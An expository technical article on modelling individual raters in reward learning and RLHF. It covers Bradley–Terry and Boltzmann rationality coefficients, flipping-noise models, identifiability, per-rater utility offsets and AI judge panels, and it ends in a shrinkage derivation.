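# Rationality coefficients and utility parameters for individual raters in reward learning

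## Comparisons, utilities and noise

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that uses people's judgments or behaviour to infer a numerical measure of what they value, which engineers call a reward and economists call a utility. Its best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in training chat assistants. People judge a language model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

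The judgments are usually comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Raters were once always people, but many are now AI models, whose habits may differ from those of people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. About an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement whose reward is hard to write by hand. The team used comparisons because people in some domains found them easier to give than numerical scores, and they proved equally useful for learning. Another reason to use them for text is that comparing two answers is often much easier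 than writing an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). However, each comparison carries little information because it records which response won but not by how much.

### Pooling the answers

A dataset of comparisons may come from twenty raters or from thousands, but the usual practice is to treat them as one rater and fit a single reward function to all the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as more common than learning each person's preferences separately. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) traces it to the standard training objective, which drops the index that records who gave each answer.

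There are decent reasons for this. The reinforcement-learning stage needs one number per response to maximise, and a thousand reward functions do not supply one without a rule for combining them. There is also little data for fitting a separate reward function to each person. Raj takes 26,876 comparisons by 1,391 participants, or about 19 each, from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments of chatbot responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a given response typically appears in only one comparison.

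For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers collected comparisons from human crowdworkers, about twenty of whom at one point supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers did not filter workers by how often they agreed with anyone else, and they weighted all the comparisons they kept equally. They hoped that diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

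Whether aggregating raters' answers recovers the true signal depends on why the raters disagree. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify this recovery as an underlying assumption. They find it reasonable when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Disagreement is then mostly random error, which averaging cancels. If raters want different things, averaging cancels those differences as well. The choice of whose answers to keep can also matter a good deal. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent human raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

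### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to utilities, one needs a rule that connects them. The rule in general use is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each option i a utility u_i. The probability that a rater prefers i to j is then

P(i over j) = σ(u_i − u_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal utilities give 50%, an advantage of one unit gives 73%, and an advantage of two gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess use a similar rule, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

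The log-odds of choosing i over j, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference in utility, u_i − u_j. Adding ten to every utility therefore leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the absolute level cannot be determined from any amount of comparison data. Fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression, which finds the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. In RLHF, a neural network computes the utility from the text of the prompt and response, so a reward model can score responses that nobody has compared.

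In the traditional account, the formula yields a probability because the rater's perception is noisy. Each time a rater looks at option i, the rater perceives u_i plus a random error, and picks whichever option seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values), their difference follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models every human rater in the RLHF pipeline with this kind of noise, then averages their choice probabilities into a pooled win probability, to which the reward model is fitted.

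Sun and colleagues derive the same Bradley–Terry formula from raters who have no noise. Each rater judges an option by its true utility plus a personal bias and always answers accordingly, so the only randomness is in which rater is drawn from the population. The formula follows if the differences between biases have a logistic distribution. A 73% win rate for i in the pooled answers therefore doesn't show whether every rater picks i 73% of the time or 73% of raters always pick i and the rest never do.

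Individual raters are certainly inconsistent to some degree. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. The figure was 74% when the original preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. The sample is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that disagreement in preference data comes entirely from differing tastes.

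### The rationality coefficient

The plain Bradley–Terry model fixes the amount of noise. A common extension makes it adjustable with a rationality coefficient β:

P(i over j) = σ(β(u_i − u_j)).

Researchers call a rater who follows this rule Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, because the same exponential law describes how particles spread over energy levels at a given temperature. They call 1/β the noise temperature by analogy. A rater with a high noise temperature chooses almost at random.

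Since β multiplies the log-odds, its effect at a fixed gap in utility is easy to calculate:

| β | Noise temperature 1/β | Picks the better option, gap of 1 | Picks the better option, gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 60% | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

For any β above zero, the rater chooses the better option with a probability above 50%. Lowering β toward zero moves that probability closer to 50% but never below it.

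*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) argues for this form of noise from the principle of maximum entropy, which tells a modeller to assume nothing beyond what is known. If all the modeller knows about a person is that their choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average, the distribution that assumes the least is the Boltzmann one, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. This argument makes the Boltzmann distribution a sensible default, but it does not show that people behave this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that inferring people's values accurately will require richer models of imperfect rationality.

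Under the Boltzmann rule, mistakes almost disappear when the gap in value is large enough. Even at β = 0.4, a rater picks the better of two options 98% of the time when the gap is ten units. Christiano and colleagues departed from this rule early on. They thought people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is, so they assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which caps the probability of a correct choice at 95%. In what follows, "careless" describes a rater with a low β, who responds weakly to differences in value, rather than one who sometimes answers at random.

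Few pipelines use this freedom in practice. Reward models usually set β to 1 implicitly, and Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that researchers typically hold it constant across raters and comparisons. The name "rationality coefficient" can also be misleading. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), which estimates such a coefficient for each of a set of AI judges, cautions that it measures how sharply a judge discriminates along the ranking the model has learned, not objective correctness. A rater with excellent but unusual judgment could receive a low coefficient.

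### An equation for each rater

Nothing so far distinguishes one rater from another. To do that, write k for the rater and let i be the option in the first position on the screen. A general model for rater k's choice is

log-odds of i over j = β_k[(u_i + δ_ki) − (u_j + δ_kj)] + b_k.

Its terms are these:

- u_i is the shared utility of option i, the value that the model takes all raters to have in common.
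- δ_ki is the utility offset, the distance between rater k's own utility for option i and the shared one. Someone who dislikes jokes in a serious answer has negative offsets for the responses that contain them.
- β_k is rater k's rationality coefficient. It multiplies the difference between the rater's own utilities, offsets included, so a person can follow peculiar tastes with great consistency.
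- b_k is the presentation effect, a pull toward an option because of how it is shown, whatever its content. A rater with b_k = 2.2 picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, and swapping the responses moves the advantage to the other one.

Rater k's score for option i is S_ki = β_k(u_i + δ_ki). Without a presentation effect, the log-odds that rater k chooses i over j are S_ki − S_kj.

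Recent work on AI judges contains both halves of this equation. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each judge a full set of scores and splits them into a consensus, the judge's sensitivity to that consensus, and a remainder for systematic disagreement. The remainder corresponds to the product β_kδ_ki. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a judge's sensitivity with an effect of display position, and adds terms for response length and for whether the response comes from the judge's own model family.

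This model has simpler models as special cases. Without offsets or presentation effects, raters differ only in β_k. If every β_k is 1 and there are no presentation effects, raters differ only in their offsets, and removing those offsets as well gives the Bradley–Terry model.

### The careless rater and the decided rater

A small example shows why the distinction is troublesome. Three responses, A, B and C, have shared utilities 1, 0 and −1, so the shared order is A, B, C. Two raters compare all three pairs many times, and neither cares which response appears first.

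The careless rater has ordinary tastes and a lot of noise: β = 0.4 and no offsets. The decided rater has scores of 6 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C. Taking this rater's β as 1, those scores amount to offsets of 5 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C, perhaps because A and C are brief and B is long-winded. The equation gives the following probabilities:

| | Prefers A to B | Prefers B to C | Prefers A to C | Average agreement with the shared order |
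|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless rater | 60% | 60% | 69% | 63% |
| Decided rater | 99.8% | 1.8% | 88% | 63% |

The careless rater slightly favors the shared order on every pair. The decided rater is close to certain about two of the pairs, and on one of those, B against C, strongly disagrees with everyone else. Each agrees with the shared order about 63% of the time, so a project manager who ranked raters by agreement would rank these two equally, even though they are very different.

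The figure is realistic. In the Anthropic project, average agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers was also about 63%, which the researchers called poor. That number alone could result from careless raters, raters with firm preferences, or any mixture of the two.

How to handle disagreement between raters depends on whether it comes from noise or from a difference in taste. Collecting more answers helps with noise, since errors cancel in a large enough average, but it does harm when tastes differ. When the two raters above contribute equal numbers of answers, B beats C only 31% of the time, so the fitted reward ranks C above B, even though the careless rater leans toward B. Collecting more data in the same proportions would only make that ranking look more secure.

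Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous answers to forced choices determine the average preference on a question, but not how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters. An even split could come from raters who all choose at random or from two opposed camps that always answer the same way. No statistical test on such data can reliably distinguish these cases.

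If each judgment is labelled with the rater's name, the rows of the table can be distinguished, provided that each rater has judged each pair many times, which real raters seldom have. If each of these two raters answered every pair just once, the decided rater would most probably choose A over B, C over B and A over C, and the careless rater would give the same three answers about one time in six. Agreement rates alone could not tell the two apart.

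## One rationality coefficient per rater

When each answer is labeled with its rater, the simplest model that lets raters differ uses one set of utilities for everyone and one reliability number per rater. The modeler has to decide how unreliable raters make mistakes. They may sometimes give the reverse of the right answer, however easy the question, or they may have a low rationality coefficient and make fewer mistakes as the gap in utility grows.

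### Flipped answers and noisy answers

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced the best-known model of flipped answers, Crowd-BT, to rank documents from the judgments of paid online workers. Take a pair in which i really is better than j. Rater k says so with probability η_k and gives the opposite answer otherwise. The true order is itself uncertain, and the model assigns it the Bradley–Terry probability, so

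P(rater k picks i over j) = η_k σ(u_i − u_j) + (1 − η_k) σ(u_j − u_i).

A rater with η_k = 1 follows the plain Bradley–Terry model. At η_k = 0.5 the formula gives 50% for every pair, so the rater's answers have no influence on the fitted utilities. Below 0.5 the rater is wrong more often than right, out of malice or because they misread an instruction, and the model treats each answer as evidence for the opposite preference.

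As the gap in utility grows, the probability of a correct answer rises toward a limit of η_k. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which is algebraically identical to Crowd-BT with η_k = 0.95 for every rater.

A noise temperature imposes no such ceiling. The table below compares the careless rater, whose β is 0.4, with a rater who flips answers and has η = 0.71. With these values, the two raters perform equally well at a gap of one unit.

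| Gap in utility | Flipping rater is correct | Careless rater is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 66% | 69% |
| 5 | 71% | 88% |
| 10 | 71% | 98% |

Flipping and temperature are practically indistinguishable on close comparisons, and only questions with an obvious answer separate them. Flipping naturally describes a rater who skips some of the questions or misclicks, while a temperature better describes one who reads everything but judges quality imprecisely.

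Experiments on real data have not settled which description fits people better. Chen and colleagues collected 12,728 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read, using documents with known grade levels. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, against 68.6% for a model with a noise variance for each rater and 68.2% for plain Bradley–Terry. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a slightly smaller version of the same dataset. Crowd-BT scored 70.0%, the paper's own model with rationality coefficients 69.6%, and plain Bradley–Terry 68.0%.

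They also used 250,249 judgments from 4,091 people about which of two faces was older. All three methods scored between 79.0% and 79.2% on this data. One likely reason is that the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed questions with a large age gap. Such screening removes people who flip answers but tends to keep those who are merely noisy.

The differences grew when Shejole and colleagues added simulated bad raters to the face data: random clickers, raters who favored one side of the screen, raters who reversed their answers, and a mixture of these. As the bad raters' share rose to 44%, the plain Bradley–Terry ranking got much worse. Models with rationality coefficients held up best, followed by Crowd-BT. So modelling reliability in some form seems to matter more than the choice between flipping and temperature, at least when the crowd contains many people who aren't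 trying.

Both kinds of model need some reason to trust the majority, because every choice probability stays the same if we reverse the sign of every utility and replace each η_k by 1 − η_k (or each β_k by −β_k). The same data could therefore come from a crowd in which a few raters usually choose the worse option, or from a crowd in which most do and the true ranking is the opposite.

Chen and colleagues simulated raters who were right only a third of the time on average. When the fitting procedure started by assuming that every rater was reliable, it ordered only 11% of pairs correctly, so the ranking it produced was mostly reversed. Starting instead from estimates of each rater's quality, based on five questions with known answers, raised the figure to 90%. A common alternative is to require every β_k to be positive, which assumes that every rater is right more often than wrong.

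### What comparisons determine

Comparisons reveal only the ratios between raters' rationality coefficients. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* contains a proof, for AI judges that compare the answers of other AI systems and follow the Boltzmann rule, each with its own β_k. The log-likelihood of a dataset is the sum, over all recorded choices, of

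log σ(β_k(u_winner − u_loser)).

Statisticians call a parameter identified if unlimited data of the given kind would pin it down to one value. The theorem states how far the parameters here fall short of that. Suppose at least two options differ in utility, and suppose two sets of parameters, (u, β) and (u′, β′), give the same probability for every pair and every judge. Then there are numbers a ≠ 0 and c such that

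u′_i = a·u_i + c for every option, and β′_k = β_k/a for every judge.

Conversely, any change of this form leaves all the probabilities alone.

Because σ is strictly increasing, two sets of parameters that give equal probabilities must satisfy β_k(u_i − u_j) = β′_k(u′_i − u′_j). For each judge, the new utilities are therefore the old ones multiplied by β_k/β′_k and shifted by a constant. This factor must be the same for every judge, because the judges share their utilities and at least two of the options differ in utility, so every judge's coefficient has changed in the same proportion. If each judge had a separate list of utilities, the factors could differ.

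For example, suppose the careless rater has a careful colleague with β = 2. If we multiply the utilities of A, B and C by ten and divide the coefficients by ten, to 0.04 and 0.2, no prediction changes, and the careful rater is still five times as sensitive as the careless one. The condition that two options differ in utility is also necessary, because if all options were equally good, everyone would choose at random and the answers would contain no information about anyone's β.

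Unique values require a convention. The judge-aware framework constrains the utilities to sum to zero, which removes the shift, and the logarithms of the coefficients to sum to zero, which sets their geometric mean to 1. In the example, this makes the coefficients 0.45 and 2.24. Shejole and colleagues instead scale the utilities to have a root-mean-square of 1 and let the coefficients adjust.

Under the first convention, a judge's coefficient depends on which other judges are in the panel. In one panel of eight AI judges, the estimates ranged from 0.046 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to 3.51 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo. Dropping the DeepSeek judge and renormalising, with the utilities otherwise unchanged, would lower Kimi's coefficient to about 2.3, even though its answers would be the same. Coefficients from different panels are not comparable without a common reference point.

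Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, also conclude that when raters share utilities, their observed choices identify the ratios between their coefficients without extra calibration data. They report that joint estimation improved performance in an action-advice setting, where agents build policies using the learned utilities as rewards.

Comparisons alone cannot determine the absolute value of β_k, so estimating it requires other information, such as payments. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) considers people who choose between allocations with known payments. It counts one unit of payment as one unit of utility, so how strongly a person responds to a difference in payment determines that person's β_k.

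Crowd-BT has less of this problem. Its η_k sets the ceiling on a rater's accuracy, while the utilities set how quickly accuracy approaches that ceiling. Doubling every utility alters the shape of the curve in a way that no change in η_k can undo.

### Estimating utilities and coefficients together

In the temperature model, the unknown rationality coefficients multiply the unknown utilities, so the likelihood can have more than one peak. But either set is easy to estimate when the other is held fixed. Estimating the utilities is then ordinary logistic regression, and estimating each β_k is logistic regression with a single unknown. Most methods alternate between these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

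Shejole and colleagues use a mathematical identity that turns each half into a least-squares problem with an exact solution. Let d be the winner's utility minus the loser's in one of rater k's comparisons, under the current estimates. The update is

β_k = Σd / (2Σκd²),

where the sums run over rater k's comparisons and κ is a positive weight computed from the previous round. An answer that agrees with the current ranking has a positive d and adds to the numerator. An answer that contradicts it subtracts, and contradicting a large gap subtracts more. On the face data this procedure took about 7 seconds, against 138 for Crowd-BT.

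In simulations where no rater systematically reversed answers, Shejole and colleagues found that models with a reliability number per rater did somewhat worse than models without one when data were sparse, because they had too few answers to estimate it. When a rater has given few answers, they may also all agree with the ranking. The likelihood then keeps rising as β_k grows, so β_k has no finite estimate unless something, such as a prior distribution, limits it.

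### Predicting the coefficient from a rater's profile

One remedy for short records is to let similar people share information. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make the coefficient a function of the human rater's characteristics:

β_k = ψ₀(x_k) + w·ψ(x_k).

Here x_k is the rater's profile (age, education, location and so on), ψ₀ and ψ are features the researcher computes from it, and w is a list of weights to learn. The shared utility of a response is also a weighted sum, θ·φ, where φ is a list of numbers a language model computes from the prompt and response. Earlier work in reward learning often assumed the raters' parameters were known. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), for instance, uses differences in rationality to choose which rater to query next.

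The algorithm alternates between two blocks of parameters, taking one gradient step on θ with w fixed, then one on w with the new θ fixed. Liu and colleagues prove that if the starting point is close enough to the truth and the two blocks interact only weakly, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor. For squared error, this floor is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons.

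The term ψ₀ fixes the scale because no weight in w multiplies it. Without it, one could double w, halve θ and get the same predictions. Liu and colleagues state the condition as ψ₀ not being zero everywhere, but that is not quite enough. If ψ₀ were a weighted sum of the other features, w could absorb it and the rescaling would be possible again. Their later assumption about the information matrix excludes this case.

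In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true parameters between 94.8% and 95.8% of the time. For real data they turned to PRISM, and built 42,306 comparisons from the scores that about 1,500 participants gave to chatbot responses. The fixed term was the first entry of the participant's profile, and the other entries received weights. These are some of the estimates, each relative to a baseline group:

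| Characteristic | Estimated difference in β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age 35–44 | 0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 |
| Age 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Lives in the US | 0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

The intervals are probably too narrow. The theory behind them assumes independent comparisons, but each participant contributed about 28 on average, and several of those could come from one set of scores for the same prompt. Oddly, fluency in English matters much less than age. Liu and colleagues interpret these numbers as differences in rationality, but older participants may instead have tastes closer to those the fitted reward represents.

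They then used the reward model to choose the best of up to 128 candidate answers to each of 805 prompts. Picking the answer with the highest lower confidence bound, rather than the highest estimated reward, gave a better score from an independent reward model in 17 of 20 settings, usually by a small margin. Both rules used the same fitted reward, so this result supports using confidence intervals but doesn't show whether varying β between people improved the reward.

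### Panels of AI judges

AI judges suit this kind of model in that each can judge thousands of pairs, which provides plenty of answers per rater. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* also argues that temperature is preferable to flipping here because AI judges seldom act adversarially but differ in how well they can detect small differences in quality.

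Its simulations cover panels of 5 to 20 judges comparing 10 to 100 models. With a separate coefficient for each judge, 95% confidence intervals for the utilities contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Coverage was lower when every coefficient was set to 1, and it fell further as the data grew.

To see why, suppose the careless rater and the careful colleague with β = 2 contribute equally to a pool. The pooled log-odds are 1.04 at a gap of one unit and 1.63 at a gap of two, where a Bradley–Terry model would require 2.09. No set of utilities fits such data exactly, and collecting more data narrows the interval around a wrong value. Plain Bradley–Terry still eventually ranks the options correctly in these simulations, because every judge was equally likely to see every pair and better options therefore win more often in the pool. However, it gets the distances between the options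 wrong.

The gains on real comparisons are modest. Ten AI judges assessed conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots. Giving each judge a coefficient raised the rank correlation between the judges' ranking and one fitted to human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which matched its reputation at the time, but GPT-4's utility was 0.728 and Claude-v1's was 0.725, with intervals of about ±0.21 around each.

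The framework's reported advantages also include narrower confidence intervals, with an average width of 0.264 against 0.278 without judge coefficients. I would not put much weight on that, since the units differ between the two fits. The utilities span 1.31 units with judge coefficients and 1.93 without them, so the intervals with judge coefficients are wider relative to that span.

Another test used six weak judges and two strong ones. Fitting a coefficient for each judge raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but the reference came from the same model fitted to the full dataset, which favors that model. The two judges the researchers had marked as strong beforehand also received the two highest coefficients, which is more persuasive evidence.

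Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, fit a similar model to a jury of eight small open-weight language models. They estimate each judge's noise temperature, 1/β_k, using the probability the judge assigns to each answer instead of just its choice. Before fitting, they average each judge's probabilities over the two display orders. This keeps an order effect from favoring either answer, but it also pulls a strongly affected judge's probabilities toward 50%.

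They scored each method by the rank correlation between its ranking and human scores, on summaries of news articles (SummEval) and on dialogue responses (Topical-Chat). These are averages over four aspects of quality:

| Model | Data from judges | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all judges equal | choices | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| Bradley–Terry, all judges equal | probabilities | 0.494 | 0.585 |
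| One coefficient per judge | choices | 0.483 | 0.602 |
| One coefficient per judge | probabilities | 0.505 | 0.598 |
| Crowd-BT | choices | 0.484 | not tested |

Judge coefficients improve the results in every column by 0.01 to 0.03. On SummEval, using probabilities helps about twice as much as the coefficients do. When both models use only choices, temperature and flipping perform equally well, as they nearly did for human raters. With probabilities, the gain comes mostly from judgments of coherence, and the correlation for factual consistency falls slightly.

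Using probabilities also changes what a low coefficient can mean. A judge that assigns 55% to the better answer every time would always choose correctly, but its β_k would be low because its probabilities are so close to 50%. With choices alone, a low β_k has to come from wrong choices.

Qian and colleagues checked the coefficients against two other measurements. β_k correlated with each judge's agreement with human scores at 0.72 on SummEval and 0.67 on Topical-Chat. It correlated more strongly, at 0.90 and 0.93, with how rarely the judge's preferences formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. With eight judges these figures are rough, but they suggest that in such a panel the coefficient is a good guide to internal consistency and a fair guide to quality.

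### Agreement with the learned ranking

A rater can be internally consistent and still get a low coefficient. The decided rater almost always prefers A to C and C to B, which is an order without a cycle. Fitting a rationality coefficient to this rater's answers, with the shared utilities held at 1, 0 and −1, gives about 0.56, not far from the careless rater's 0.4. This happens because the update formula raises β_k when a rater's answers agree with the current ranking and lowers it when they contradict it, whether the contradictions are erratic or the same every time.

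Qian and colleagues point out that a very consistent minority can gain influence in their model even when it disagrees with the other judges. Consistent judges can pull the fitted ranking toward their own, which makes the majority look noisy. Qian and colleagues also concede that if most judges consistently apply a shared bias, such as a liking for long answers, no method without outside information can tell them from a majority that is right.

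All of these models therefore assume that raters share one utility. If they do, departures from the learned ranking are mistakes, and β_k is a reasonable measure of care or skill. If raters have different utilities, β_k also reflects differences in taste, because the model has no other parameter for representing disagreement.

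## Separate utility parameters for each rater

Utility offsets let a model represent someone like the decided rater, who firmly disagrees with the others, without lowering β. Most models with offsets set every β_k to 1, since a rater's own utilities can absorb any multiplier, and leave out presentation effects. The equation is then

log-odds of i over j = (u_i − u_j) + (δ_ki − δ_kj).

### Constants cancel

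This equation contains only the difference between two offsets, so a constant added to all of rater k's offsets cancels, as it does with the shared utilities. We therefore cannot tell from comparisons whether this rater likes every answer more than other people do. In RLHF, raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so a rater's enthusiasm for particular topics cancels too. If a cook loves every answer to a question about bread, we can learn from the comparisons only which of those answers the cook likes better.

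An offset therefore matters only if it differs between options. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, remove the ambiguity by making each user's utilities sum to zero. Any such rule is arbitrary, and it can change how a rater's preferences appear. With offsets of 5, 0 and 5, the decided rater seems to love the brief answers A and C. Subtracting five from each gives 0, −5 and 0, which predicts the same choices but makes the rater seem to dislike the long-winded B.

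Modellers also need a way to separate the offsets from the shared utility, because adding one to every rater's offset for option i and subtracting one from u_i changes no predictions. They can require each option's offsets to average zero across raters, or penalise large offsets, which has a similar effect.

Unlike comparisons, ratings on a fixed scale show when someone scores everything 15 points higher than other people. Wu and colleagues consider this one disadvantage of ratings, because scoring everything higher doesn't indicate which item a person prefers. Turning the ratings into comparisons removes this difference.

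### Forms of offset

The most flexible form gives each rater a free utility parameter for every option. This can work for a small, fixed set of options that everyone compares many times. It fails for chatbot responses because most of them appear in only one comparison, and a rater's answers then carry no information about that rater's parameters for new responses.

One can also drop the shared utility and give each rater a separate utility for every item. This allows the same predictions, since any list of utilities can be written as u_i + δ_ki. But it changes the estimates for a rater with little data, because there is no longer a shared value to rely on. Wu and colleagues address this by assuming that raters belong to a few types and that raters of the same type have the same utilities. Their algorithm counts each rater's wins minus losses for every item, groups raters with similar counts,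 and fits a Bradley–Terry model to each group. With 100 items, this replaces 4,950 possible comparisons per rater with 100 counts, which are much less noisy. They prove that when the numbers of raters and items are similar, the number of comparisons needed per rater grows roughly with the square of the number of types, apart from logarithmic factors.

A more economical form attaches the offset to features of the response, such as length or tone:

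δ_ki = Σ_f a_kf x_if,

where x_if is the amount of feature f in response i and a_kf is rater k's extra liking for it. If B is long-winded and A and C are not, a single weight of −5 on long-windedness describes the decided rater. It also predicts what this rater will think of other long-winded answers. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same linear form for the whole reward, with separate weights for each type of person.

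The features can be extracted from the preference data itself. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, neural networks that describe a text's internal representation using a few active features, many of which people can interpret. Movva and colleagues tested personal weights on Community Alignment, a dataset of human preferences from 15,000 participants in five countries. They report that giving each annotator separate weights on the more subjective features improved predictions of that annotator's choices.

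Another approach learns a few shared taste dimensions from everyone's comparisons and gives each rater a weight on each. *LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) both write a rater's utility as

u_i + δ_ki = Σ_j w_kj φ_j(i).

Each φ_j is a base reward function that all raters share, and w_kj is rater k's weight on it. With eight base functions, a new rater adds eight unknown weights, which *LoRe* estimates from a few comparisons while keeping the base functions fixed.

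LoRe requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so with a single dimension every rater has the same reward. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRe with a version that allows negative weights, using simulated users who often wanted opposite things. With one dimension, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices, about the same as guessing, while the version with negative weights predicted 89%. LoRe also reached 89% once it had two dimensions, one for each direction of the same taste.

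When weights can be negative, the data don't determine the individual dimensions. One can mix the dimensions together and adjust everyone's weights to compensate, without changing any rater's overall reward or any prediction. A label such as "formality" on one dimension may therefore describe an arbitrary result of the fitting procedure.

### Taste and bias

An offset measures how far a rater departs from the shared utility, but not whether the departure belongs in the reward. One reasonable definition is that a departure is a taste if it reflects what the rater wants from an answer, and a bias if the rater would disown it after noticing it. The pull toward whichever answer appears first, b_k, is easy to classify as a bias because few people would defend it.

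A liking for long answers is much harder to classify. One rater may read everything and value the extra detail, while another skims and takes length as a sign of effort. If an additional 100 words raise the log-odds by 0.8 for both of them, any dataset is equally likely under either explanation. OSCAR, the model of AI judges described earlier, includes a term for response length to separate it from quality. A model of personal tastes could estimate the same number and use it to give the rater longer answers.

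*JudgmentBench* (2026) tested the effect of length experimentally, but cautions that the result does not separate length bias from substantive quality. Twelve human annotators made 300 new judgments on pairs they had already judged, with the originally excellent output now compared to a new, long version of its competitor. In a simple model of the results, reversing which output is longer changes only the sign of the length effect. If L is the preference associated with length and Q is the preference due to everything else, the total preference is Q + L before the reversal and Q − L after it, so half the difference is L. A longer text usually has more in it, so L includes whatever the additional material is worth to the reader.

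An average across raters can hide individual preferences. In 66,540 held-out comparisons from Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that picking the answer with more words predicted the human choice only 50.8% of the time. Either few of these raters care about length, or some prefer longer answers and others prefer shorter ones, so their preferences cancel out in the average.

Sometimes developers overrule a preference without asking whether it is sincere. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, the chatbot-voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Relabeling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. Those votes may well have expressed what the users wanted. The researchers changed them because they judged the content harmful, not because a model fitted the votes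 poorly.

### Apparent taste from few answers

Offsets are easy to overestimate when a rater has answered only a few questions. Suppose nobody cares about length, and each rater compares six pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short. By chance, 22% of raters will pick the same length at least five times. A separate fit for each rater would estimate a preference for length of log 5, or about 1.6 units, for someone who chose five long answers and one short one, and an infinite preference for someone who chose six long answers. With 60 pairs, fewer than one rater in a million would have a split of 50 to 10 or more uneven.

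*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, by Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), describes this problem for workers who label text. A pooled model assumes that all annotators are alike, and an unpooled model fits each one separately. A partially pooled model gives each annotator separate parameters but regularises them toward the population average. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues found that models with annotator parameters generally did best, although unpooled ones could overfit. They recommend partial pooling particularly where each person has given few answers.

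### The shrinkage weight

Shrinkage pulls a rater's estimate toward the group average, and simple algebra gives the best strength for this pull. Let δ be a rater's true offset from the group average, and let τ² be the variance of δ across raters. The rater's own answers give an estimate d = δ + e, where the error e has mean zero and variance V. The shrunk estimate is ωd, with a weight ω between 0 and 1.

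Its error is

ωd − δ = ωe − (1 − ω)δ.

If e and δ are uncorrelated, the expected squared error is

ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ².

The first part comes from noise in the rater's answers and grows with ω. The second comes from ignoring real differences between raters and shrinks as ω grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives ωV = (1 − ω)τ², and therefore

ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

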